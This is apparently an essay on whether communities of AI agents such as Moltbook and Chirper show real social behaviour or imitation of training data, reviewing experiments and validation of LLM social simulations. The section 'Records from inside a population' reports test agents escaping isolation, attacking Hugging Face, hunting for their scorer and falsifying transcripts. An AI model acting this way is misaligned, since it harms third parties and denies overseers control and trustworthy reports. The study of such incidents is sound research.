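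Training almost certainly produced the lopsided responses too, as a defender of leakage could reply, since the responses have to come from the model's weights and the prompt. Ashery and colleagues found a bias by the second encounter in a version of Llama 3.1 without the final stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions. But nobody had published the result that groups choosing between Q and M end up with M, so the agents can't have been reproducing it. The defender is now claiming that training shaped how the models respond, rather than that the models knew the outcome. This would be true whichever letter won, so it describes the responses that interaction acted on but can't replace interaction as an explanation of the outcome.

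The tipping points also move the ratio away from 1, though much less. In Bin Tareaf's study, all seven models with a measurable threshold fell outside the human range of 21% to 25%. If the models were reproducing a memorized figure, their thresholds would be near that range. But the models in *Machine Spirits* showed knowledge of the study and still gave the wrong number, so imitation of the human result might also produce thresholds outside the range.

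Some findings instead favor imitation. In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can gain by betraying a partner, and they often do so in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always the better choice. One model, Qwen3-32B, still betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds, after cooperating in all of the first nine. The new payoffs don't explain these betrayals, but a model repeating the usual pattern from its training data might well behave this way.

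### The lobster religion

The existence of Crustafarianism has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an agent would be about as likely to write lobster scripture from its training and prompt alone as it would be after other agents had written some. A single post may imitate the training data, the prompt and other agents' posts at the same time.

The details of a post are better evidence than its general theme of whether an agent has read the Tenets on Moltbook. Suppose researchers asked 1,000 agents that had never seen Moltbook to found a religion about lobsters, and 300 described moulting as rebirth, but only two wrote a Tenet in almost the same words as one on Moltbook. Suppose that among 1,000 agents with the Tenets in their feed, the numbers were 600 and 100. Agents that had seen the Tenets would then be twice as likely to describe moulting as rebirth, but 50 times as likely to write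 a Tenet in almost the same words. These figures are invented, but researchers could collect real ones cheaply.

Even a ratio of 50 would show only that the agent had copied other agents' text. Such copying is imitation, but it is also one way local interaction spreads a pattern. Whether the religion is emergent in Azhar's sense depends on how far it spread and what kept it going. It had too few posts and subscribers to be an order across the whole population, though it might have been one within a small community.

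The case for novelty isn't much stronger. Science fiction often describes minds that outlive their bodies as stored data, so the idea of surviving through file backups was probably in the base models' training data, even if few human religions have included it. Combining the idea with lobsters may be new, but confirming that would require searching the training data, which the companies behind most leading models don't publish.

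A closer counterpart to collective bias would be a Tenet that single agents rarely propose but that groups of agents regularly adopt. Training and the prompt could not explain such a Tenet without the exchanges between agents. Finding one would require many separate groups, and Moltbook is a single group.

### Does imitation disqualify a population?

Barrie and Törnberg end by complicating their own objection. They cite the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who held that social science concepts can become part of the practices they describe and change them. They also cite research that, by their account, found economics students more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games. They call this a human form of data leakage. The students may not have learned this behavior from their courses, since people who choose economics may already differ from others. Even if they did, their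 coordination would still be real.

People learn most of their institutions from others. British drivers keep left because somebody taught them to, and keeping left is still a convention. David Lewis's definition of a convention concerns what people now expect and prefer, whatever the source of those expectations. If agents learned matching expectations in training and conformed because of them, a practice could meet his definition on the day their forum opened.

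The source of a lasting pattern does matter under the working definition of a social system, which requires that the members' dependence on one another produced the pattern. British drivers learned to drive on the left from earlier British drivers, so the population itself has passed the practice on. The first agents on Moltbook had no earlier agents there to learn from, and what they brought with them came mostly from people. Later agents could learn more from earlier ones if companies train new models on what agents have written.

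Copies of one model also share what they learned in training, whereas people in a group know different things. If one of 24 volunteers has read about the naming game, only that person's choices are directly affected, but an outcome memorised by a base model is known to all 24 agents, who could then agree at their first meeting without learning anything from one another. The even split in first choices between Q and M is therefore an essential part of the evidence, because it shows that the agents started without an agreed letter, whatever else they had in common.

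Imitation is an advantage for researchers who want stand-ins for people. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with data from Voat, a real site similar to Reddit. Critics of such simulations say that models trained on toxic discussions will reproduce the toxicity whatever the platform's design. The study accepts that models carry toxic patterns from their training and says that this makes the simulation possible. It still had to check which patterns came from interaction. Comments were more toxic than posts on both forums, and a test that shuffled the depth of comments indicated that this came from a general difference between posts and comments, not from participants provoking one another as a thread went on.

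## What do experiments and internal records add to outside observation?

Moltbook has only one history, so even a complete copy of its public posts can't show what the same agents would have written if they had never interacted. It also doesn't show which posts an agent had read before writing its own. To find out, researchers need either control over the agents or access to their logs.

### Comparisons that need control

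Suppose a laboratory sets up a private forum for 100 agents and knows each one's base model, persona file and schedule. It could run the forum normally, then run it again with one thing changed:

| Change | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Each agent runs alone on an empty forum | Other agents' posts affect what it writes |
| Agents read as many posts as before, but from randomly chosen authors | Particular relationships matter |
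| The harness clears all files and session history between visits | Agents carry something over from one visit to the next |
| Half the agents switch to another base model | The pattern depends on the model |
| Several copies of the forum start from the same state | Early accidents affect where a population ends up |

An empty forum is a crude comparison because an agent there has less text in its input, which alone could change what it writes. A better comparison would give the agent a recorded feed from an earlier run, where nobody can respond to it. If agents behave the same way with live and recorded feeds, they are reacting to the text, and whether anyone responds to them doesn't affect their behavior.

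In *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) compared random with fixed partners in populations of simple rule-following programs without language models. With random partners, cooperation based on returning favours collapsed as the population grew from 20 to 40, because the same two programs rarely met again, but fixed partners restored cooperation.

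In an experiment with language models, an agent had to decide whether to give part of its endowment to a partner. In the main model tested, agents stopped giving after a single report that the partner had once kept a donation. The same report about somebody else, which served as something like a placebo, had no detectable effect, so the agents weren't just reacting to the report's negative tone.

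Wu and Xiao measure a social mechanism, such as gossip, against a matched population without it:

*E* = Σ *q*ⱼΔⱼ + interactions

Here *q*ⱼ is how often one route of influence reaches a decision, and Δⱼ is how much it changes the decision when it does. Gossip that reaches 5% of decisions and lowers giving by 40 percentage points in those cases would lower overall giving by only two points. In one of the study's language-model populations of 64 agents, gossip didn't reach a single decision in 945 opportunities. An outside observer might have concluded that the agents ignored it. The null result on upvotes from Moltbook is ambiguous in the same way.

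The isolated and forum runs also have to take place at the same time, because agents' behavior can change while the model name stays the same. In one case, the share of agents that gave without any information about their partner rose from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days. A laboratory that tested isolated agents on Monday and the forum on Friday could mistake a change like that for social influence.

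### Twenty copies of one forum

In 2006 the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which about 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors couldn't see what others had chosen. The researchers assigned the rest at random to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different worlds, although the songs most popular with visitors who saw no counts rarely did badly.

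Researchers could start 20 copies of a forum with identical agents and no contact between copies. If all 20 produce a lobster religion, the explanation is something they share, such as the base model, the prompts or the platform's lobster jokes. But interaction may still have been necessary. In the naming game, all 40 groups running on Llama 3 settled on M, although single agents had no preference for it. Researchers would therefore also have to run the agents alone. If the agents still invent a lobster religion without reading one another's posts, the forum contributed little to it.

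Suppose instead that eight copies end up worshipping lobsters, seven the backup file and five the moon, and that in each copy about 90 of the 100 agents share the local belief. Agents choosing independently would be very unlikely to produce this. If each chose lobsters with a probability of 40%, the backup file with 35% and the moon with 25%, every copy would contain all three beliefs in roughly those proportions. Such strong agreement within copies that differ from each other would mean that agents had followed others in their own copy. Since the copies started out the same, the winning belief must have depended on what happened in each copy, perhaps only on which agent posted first.

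Researchers could test whether a chance event caused an outcome by introducing that event deliberately. They might publish the same scripture during the first hour in ten randomly chosen copies of the community and see whether lobster worship develops more often in those copies than in the others.

Even 20 copies of the forum would leave some doubt. If one in eight would normally develop a different religion, all 20 would still develop the same one about 7% of the time (0.875²⁰).

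### Thirteen agents on Moltbook

Putting a few agents with known settings on the real site takes fewer resources. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, from May 2026, did this with 13 OpenClaw agents for a week. A timer woke each agent about every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions. One agent was a control that used default settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had different persona files, four ran on different base models, and four had different rules about autonomy and memory.

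| What varied | Agents | Average words per post or comment | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 1 | 92 | 8 |
| Persona file | 4 | 9 to 261 | 4 to 9 |
| Base model | 4 | 96 to 216 | 1 to 6 |
| Autonomy and memory | 4 | 66 to 93 | 4 to 11 |

The researchers conclude that the persona file has the strongest effect, especially on length, but the files largely dictated this result. Oracle, the agent that averaged nine words, had been instructed that one precise sentence beats a paragraph. It had also been instructed never to ask questions, and it asked none. Contrarian, instructed to play devil's advocate, used phrases of disagreement about three times as often as the control. These results show that agents followed their persona files for a week on a busy forum, but they don't show how much a less explicit personality would matter.

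Only the rules on autonomy and memory formed a true factorial design, in which every level of one factor appears with every level of the other. Among the agents told to act freely, the one with memory used eight submolts and the one without used five. Among the cautious agents, the one with memory used four and the one without used 11. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it forms no habits, but only the cautious agents fit that pattern. Each condition had only one agent, so either difference could be ordinary variation between agents with the same settings.

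The memory condition may not have worked as intended either. The researchers told agents without memory to treat every session as a fresh start, and wiped their files. But according to the paper, OpenClaw kept one session open per agent across wake-ups. If that applied to these agents, their input could still have included records of earlier visits.

The comparison of base models has a similar flaw. The control's wake-up prompt told it to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the prompts for agents on other models told them only to engage with the platform. The control's wide choice of submolts is more likely due to its model or wake-up prompt than to its default configuration, because the agents on other models had the same persona file and rules but used between one and six submolts. The researchers attribute the wide choice to the default configuration and not to the model.

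All 13 agents worked from a custom checklist whose first step was to answer comments on their own posts. This setup could have shown whether Moltbook's own checklist was keeping threads shallow, but the study didn't measure how long conversations lasted. At least two of its agents talked to each other, so they weren't fully independent cases. Because the study varied only the agents' own settings, it can't show how much they were responding to anyone else. To measure that, researchers would need to give identical agents different feeds.

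### When the experiment contains its result

Oracle's brevity is a mild example of a common problem in laboratory studies. *The PIMMUR Principles* sets out six requirements for simulations that make claims about human society:

- **Profile:** agents differ in background, values or personality.
- **Interaction:** they react to what other agents do, not to a summary supplied by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they carry information from one round to the next.
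- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't steer them towards the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** they don't know what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** the researcher compares the results with data from people, not only with a theoretical model.

The researchers audited 576 studies from 350 papers against six requirements. Where there was enough information to judge, 93% met the requirement for interaction, but only 47% met minimal control, 38% unawareness and 36% realism. Only 14 studies met all six.

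Six recent models correctly inferred a study's goal from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. They did so for about 95% of bargaining games but only 25% of open-ended agent societies. The open-ended societies are the most like Moltbook, but that group had only ten studies. In an earlier pilot with older models, the rate was 50.8%. The researchers take the rise as a sign that the problem grows as models improve, but the pilot also covered a different and much smaller set of papers.

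The figures for minimal control depend heavily on which model is used to judge the studies. GPT-5.6 classified 28% of them as free of unnecessary steering, while Gemini 3.7 classified 73% that way. Agreement with human judges on a small sample was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.49.

The researchers also repeated five published experiments with the faults removed. In one, about the spread of fake news, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Deleting that instruction cut the share of agents that believed the news from 56% to 33%, so it had caused much of the effect.

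Another experiment tested Fritz Heider's theory of social balance. In the version it used, three individuals are balanced if all are friends, all are enemies, or two are friends with a common enemy. When the prompt stated who liked whom, 60.7% of the groups ended up balanced, and agents cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The figure was 34.4% when agents had to infer relationships from conversation.

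The balance that the researchers say vanished may never have been there. If a coin flip decided whether each pair in a group of three agents were friends or enemies, five of the eight possible outcomes, or 62.5%, would be balanced. The original result was therefore no better than chance, unless the study handled one-sided relationships in a way that lowers this figure. The redesigned version is more interesting because its result fell well below chance. Agents tended to stay friends with two others who were enemies of each other, the one pattern the theory calls unbalanced.

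In a simulation of friendship networks, a few agents still collected far more friends than the rest even when agents couldn't see how many friends anyone had and chose friends by talking to one another.

The principles are not meant for studies only of how a group of machines behaves. Such studies don't need to match human data, and a test population of identical copies is realistic if a company deploys a thousand copies of one model. Minimal control still matters, because if a prompt tells agents to found a religion, the resulting religion is poor evidence about agents as well as about people.

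### Records from inside a population

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security exercises. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, investigate for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

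Besides the messages, the researchers had about 1,300 transcripts recording what each agent read and did, and the reasoning it wrote out while working, often called its chain of thought. OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would have made the agents look more preoccupied with it than they were. It later supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from agents that had used the board in any way. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

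Researchers can use internal records to distinguish copying from independent invention, which is very hard to do from public posts. On 9 July one agent set up a personal inbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later a second agent did the same. In its reasoning, the second agent treated the inbox as a new convention that it might introduce, and Wijk and colleagues believe it arrived at the idea separately. Someone reading only the messages would probably conclude that it had copied the first agent. The following day another agent does seem to have copied the idea, since it inspected an existing inbox, noted the convention in its reasoning and made its own. About 95% of the agents ran on the same internal research model, which may help explain why two of them thought of the same solution.

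Agents also developed rules for shared work, including vetoes and requests to wait, called holds. One agent asked the board whether it should email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. A different agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold and decided to respect it anyway. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came.

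This looks like the fifth step on the ladder of claims, where members follow shared expectations, because agents reacted to others' demands and said so in their reasoning. But language models are trained to follow instructions, and Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents may have taken messages on the board as instructions. An agent that obeys a veto for this reason isn't necessarily following a group norm.

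There is also some evidence for the fourth step, where patterns outlast their members. Most of the central coordinators stopped running early on 12 July. A later group of agents found the board and adopted a method earlier agents had devised for proving who wrote a message. Wijk and colleagues didn't follow this up because the investigation covered events only up to 13 July.

### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

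The researchers had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several labels. The system found that 97 cited getting access to ExploitGym's scorer (the program that would grade their work) or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or other agents' transcripts, 25 cited an assignment and 21 cited helping their peers. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30.

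Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand the scorer. They call their answers preliminary and say they had no time to check the labels in detail. The labels also can't explain why some agents joined and others didn't, because more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began took part.

The agents' behaviour supports this motive better than the labels do. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the agents already had answers that would have earned full marks. Dennett's intentional stance is useful here because the agents' false belief explains their long effort to learn about the scorer, which they had little reason to make under the actual rules of the test.

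The evidence for altruism is more mixed. Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs but would give the others useful information. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed after its peers pressured it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Like several others, it thought its own attempt was already spoiled, so it had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also said the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Their apparent concern for each other may be a habit from that training, though people's concern for others is also shaped by their past.

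Agents may have been more candid in their reasoning than on the board. Many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about what their reasoning reveals, because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on it.

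Candid reasoning can still leave out the cause of an action. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). Models became more likely to choose (A), but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An agent might likewise write about the scorer while responding mainly to hundreds of excited messages from other agents.

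Researchers can check whether an agent's reasoning reflects a real cause by removing the supposed cause. In the fake-news experiment, agents repeated the instruction about confirmation bias in their reasoning. Deleting the instruction changed what they believed, so in that case the reasoning did reflect a real cause. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run such a test on the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it afterward.

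The researchers also relied on AI for most of the reading because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers found no sign that the analysts lied deliberately, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

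The transcripts weren't entirely reliable either. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained actions or results that an agent had falsified. The cases the researchers found were all small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

The test conditions probably created some of the behaviour. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days. A contained experiment could give half of a new population solvable tasks and the other half impossible ones, then compare how much each half collaborates. It could also tell some agents in each half that nobody will check their methods. If those agents then paid less attention to the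 scorer, that would be stronger evidence of motive than anything they wrote.

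## Do findings from one agent population hold elsewhere?

An experiment like that might explain why OpenAI's agents behaved as they did, but almost all of them ran on the same model, so the explanation might not hold for agents on other models. People who cite findings about agents usually want to apply them beyond the population studied. They may want to apply them to agents on other platforms, next year's models or human society, and the evidence for each is different.

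### Other platforms

Findings from Moltbook may not hold elsewhere, because the site has its own ranking system and instructions, and its first agents belonged to people willing to install OpenClaw in early 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as personal assistants and coding tools that post on the side. Even on Moltbook, a result from February may no longer hold, since most of the early agents soon stopped posting.

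Chirper.ai is the best-studied alternative. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of its agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. Owners gave most of the agents a short "backstory". The software kept a memory of each agent's posts and actions, and repeatedly prompted the agent to choose from a menu that included posting, replying, following and searching.

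One Chirper result matches Moltbook well. Chirper's agents were 1.91 times more likely to follow agents whose posts already resembled their own, and on Moltbook, newcomers' first posts already fitted the communities they joined. This is a good candidate for a general pattern because it appeared on two platforms with different software and owners. It is perhaps an unsurprising one, since any agent that searches for its own subject will tend to find similar agents.

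Findings on whether agents influence each other seem to differ between the two platforms. Hashemi and Macy found that connected agents' posts on Chirper became about six times more similar over a year, while Li, Li and Zhou found no visible effect of comments or votes on what Moltbook's agents wrote later. Influence may have had a better chance to build up on Chirper, because the data there cover a year instead of eleven or twelve days and every agent had a working memory.

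But the curve tracks only connected pairs. If agents across Chirper were growing more alike, connected pairs would be too. Pairs that drifted apart may also have unfollowed each other, leaving only similar pairs among the oldest connections.

The platform was also changing. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that Chirper ran on ChatGPT in its first months, but *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), which covers almost the same year as Hashemi and Macy's study, describes a pool of different models. A change of model could make many agents write more alike even if none of them learned from another.

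Hashemi and Macy also found that posts moved away from their authors' backstories, which they attribute to interaction. But according to the 2023 study, Chirper's software gradually refined each account's description of itself, which could produce the same drift. Hashemi and Macy also checked 4,805 agents that never had a backstory, and those agents' neighbours grew more similar too. Backstories therefore probably didn't cause the rise in similarity, but the other explanations remain possible. They call their study descriptive, not causal.

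Some differences between the platforms come from what researchers counted. Reciprocity was 42.8% on Chirper, while on Moltbook Holtz found 19.7% and later figures were 3% to 4%. The Chirper figure is for follows, which take one action and then persist, and the Moltbook figures are for comments, so the gap doesn't show that Chirper's agents were more sociable.

The difference in hostility between Chirper and Moltbook may be smaller than it looks. On Chirper, 31% of agents wrote at least one toxic post, and "humans" was the seventh most popular topic, with hashtags including both #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. On Moltbook, one classifier found almost no anger. But Chirper's agents averaged about 220 posts each. If every post had the same chance of being toxic, a rate of only one in 600 would be enough for 31% of agents to have written one.

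Newer agent spaces would allow a cleaner comparison. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (2026) cites a directory that listed more than 50 of them by February 2026, including the forum 4claw, the microblogging site MoltX and the professional network LinkClaws. If the same OpenClaw agents post on both Moltbook and MoltX, researchers could compare their behaviour on the two sites while the base models and persona files stay the same. EvoMap lets agents share and inherit strategies, so it may be a better place than Moltbook to look for practices that outlast the agents that started them.

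### How many observations are 3,000 agents?

Moltbook's large number of agents makes its findings look more general than they are. Agents that share a base model share its behavioral tendencies, so once a study has a thousand agents on one model, adding a thousand more provides much less information than adding a few on a different model.

Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview many pupils from a few schools. They correct for it with the design effect, which gives the number of independent observations that would carry the same information:

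effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of agents and *m* is the number in each group that shares a base model. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two agents are when they share a model than when they don't. It is 0 if sharing a model makes no difference and 1 if all agents on a model behave identically.

Take 3,000 agents in three groups of 1,000, with a modest correlation of 0.1:

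3,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) = 3,000 / 100.9 ≈ 30

Suppose 60% of these agents thank the author when they comment. With 3,000 independent observations, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. With 30, it would be about 18 points, so the true figure for agents in general could be below half.

Adding agents to the same three groups hardly increases the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ, or 3 / 0.1 = 30. Spreading the same 3,000 agents over 30 base models would raise the effective sample size to about 275.

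The correction depends on the question. If a researcher only wants to know how those three models behave in one setting, the study is measuring their shared habits, and 3,000 agents can give a precise answer. Wu and Xiao take this approach in their experiments on giving, treating each decision as a separate observation but limiting their conclusions to the model versions and prompts they tested.

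Outsiders can't apply the formula properly to Moltbook because they don't know which base model each agent runs on. Even agents on different models aren't independent, because they share the forum's instructions and much of its feed. For a claim about agent forums in general, Moltbook is one observation, regardless of how many accounts it has.

### Later models

Some findings depend on the harness, so they could change without any new training. Others depend on how much text a model can take in, or on the particular version of the model.

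| Finding | What it depends on | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and comments have no visible effect on later posts | Memory | A harness that saves scores and useful posts by default |
| Groups of Llama agents settle on M, not Q | Model version and a memory of five encounters | A new version, or a longer history in the prompt |
| Moltbook posts contain little anger | Training | A model with less training against hostile language |
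| Gossip stops working in larger groups | How many reports agents keep | More memory, or a public record |

The last row comes from Wu and Xiao's August 2026 study. They wanted to predict, before paying for a large simulation, whether a social mechanism that works in a small group would also work in a large one, so they calculated from the program's code how often the mechanism would reach a decision.

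In one test with simple rule-following programs, each program that was treated badly told four others chosen at random. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions with relevant gossip available fell from 75% to 1.3%, and the gossip almost stopped affecting behaviour. Replacing private messages with a public record kept the share near 93%. The programs responded to gossip in the same way throughout, so the difference came entirely from how widely the information spread.

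They also predicted where gossip would fail:

*N*꜀ ∝ *f*τ

*N*꜀ is the population at which gossip fails, *f* is the number of agents that hear each report, and τ is the number of rounds they keep it. Doubling either *f* or τ should double *N*꜀, so gossip should fail at the same population whether reports reach four agents and last ten rounds or reach eight and last five. With unlimited memory, *N*꜀ rose almost exactly in proportion to *f*τ (an exponent of 1.00), and two systems with different values of *f* and τ but the same product both failed at a population of about 63.

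In an earlier version of the test, programs could keep only 20 reports and the prediction failed. The exponent was 0.245, so doubling *f*τ raised the failure point by only about 18%. Wu and Xiao suggest this happened because new reports pushed out old ones. They also changed their definition of failure between the two versions, so limited memory may not be the whole explanation. If memory is the main reason, the population size at which gossip fails depends partly on how much agents remember, and measurements of it will go out of date as harnesses and context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) improve.

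With language-model agents, whether a mechanism appears to hold in a larger population can depend on one phrase in the prompt. Wu and Xiao told agents that 1, 5 or 25 participants had reported a partner, in a population of 40, 200 or 1,000. When the prompt gave only the count, agents generally responded to the number of reports, and population size had no detectable effect. When the prompt also gave the percentage (five reports are 12.5% of a population of 40 but 0.5% of 1,000), population size affected responses in both model families tested.

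Their record of predictions is mixed, and they report the failures. For an existing library of cooperation games, all 20 predicted values were correct, but that program contains no randomness, so the result confirms their reasoning more than it tests a forecast. For another published model, they underestimated the point of collapse by a factor of two to two and a half. When they moved to a second family of language models, one model stayed within the predicted range of 20 percentage points either way, but another clearly reacted to population size when they had expected it not to. They logged these predictions themselves, without independent preregistration.

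The direction of an effect was more consistent than its size. A bad report about the current partner reduced giving on five of the six models tested, even though the usual rate of giving could shift within days. A finding that one condition lowers cooperation may therefore well hold for later models, but researchers should report a specific rate, such as 60% of agents cooperating, with the model's name and a date.

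### Human societies

Researchers who use agents as stand-ins for people are continuing an older method called agent-based modelling, in which many simple programs follow rules and a social pattern emerges. In the best-known example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Critics said such programs were too crude to represent people and that their designers rarely checked them against real data. The first criticism no longer seems to apply to language models, because they can argue, remember and hold a conversation.

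Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, think they make the second one worse. They reviewed 35 papers that simulate people with interacting language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked believable, and some asked a language model to be the judge. Most used a single run, although the same simulation can turn out differently each time. (The PIMMUR audit later found similar weaknesses in a much larger set of studies.)

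They also object that researchers often check the wrong thing. Someone might build a simulated social network to find out what a new ranking algorithm would do, then validate it by showing that the posts read like real ones. Unless the algorithm uses writing style, the validation should instead test when people react to each other and how the ranking changes this.

Li and Tao (2026) go further in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*. They argue that even agents that closely resembled real individuals would not be enough to simulate a society, because social outcomes also depend on who sees what, who acts when and which actions bring rewards. Many simulations leave these matters to the prompt or to default settings. For example, a researcher studying how news of a policy spreads might put the news in every agent's prompt, so every agent knows it from the start.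 Li and Tao mention Moltbook among the demonstrations that have encouraged people to think a network of role-playing agents is already a society.

The naming game supports them, since the first choices of single Llama agents did not indicate that groups would favour M. Agents could match people perfectly when tested alone and still, as a group, produce an outcome that no human group would.

A lack of variety causes another problem. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes critics' finding that agents tend towards an "average persona", but the average person in a crowd can be a badly misleading guide to how the crowd will behave. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If these thresholds run from 0 to 99, the first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If everyone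 has a threshold of 50, nobody starts, even though the average is about the same.

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) accept many of these criticisms but think researchers can overcome them. They describe a game in which players receive the number of points they request, from 11 to 20, plus 20 more if they request exactly one less than their opponent. Language models nearly always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely around a median of 17. One remedy is to give a model much more information about each person. In a study of 1,052 Americans, researchers put long interviews with the participants into the prompts, and the agents predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.

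Anthis and colleagues' other main evidence is a test on 70 preregistered survey experiments. They write that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the effects, compared with 84% for ordinary people. They also call the measure an adjusted correlation. If it is one, GPT-4 predicted about 83% of the variation (0.91²), which is still impressive. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 where their forecasts were available.

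All this evidence concerns people answering questions alone, so it doesn't address Li and Tao's objection about populations. Li and Tao cite Anthis and colleagues for the view that faithful individual agents would be enough to produce realistic collective behaviour. This citation seems a little unfair, because Anthis and colleagues currently recommend simulations only for pilot and exploratory studies, and treat tests of large-scale policies as one of the hardest applications.

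### What would count as validation?

Anthis and colleagues put most weight on prediction. They want researchers to use simulations to forecast results that can't be in the training data, preferably in a public preregistration alongside forecasts by human experts. Accurate forecasts for one kind of study would justify using simulations for similar studies, at least exploratory ones. They also want simulations to work for humanlike reasons, since a model that gets familiar cases right in a way people wouldn't may fail on new ones.

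Li and Tao propose changing one part of the simulated environment at a time and checking whether the outcome moves in a consistent direction. The conclusion should also hold when researchers reword the prompts and rerun the simulation with different random choices. These are good tests of reliability, but a simulation of a society unlike any human one could pass them. Li and Tao also require agents to respond appropriately to incentives, and judging what is appropriate for people requires human data.

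Larooij and Törnberg set the strictest standard. They would accept a simulation calibrated closely to real people and to the mechanism under study, or one simple enough to explain a process that occurs in many settings, as Schelling's model does. They doubt that language models suit either approach, because the models are hard to calibrate and too complicated to serve as explanations. They see some promise in using language models to study how stories and shared meanings shape society, which simple programs can't represent.

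One experiment could largely satisfy all of them. Suppose a human forum plans to hide vote counts in half its communities, chosen at random. Before the change, researchers publish predictions from a simulation run many times on several base models, along with predictions from experts and a simple rule-based model. If the simulation's predictions are the most accurate, and are again when the forum changes its ranking, the simulation has probably captured something about how people there affect one another.
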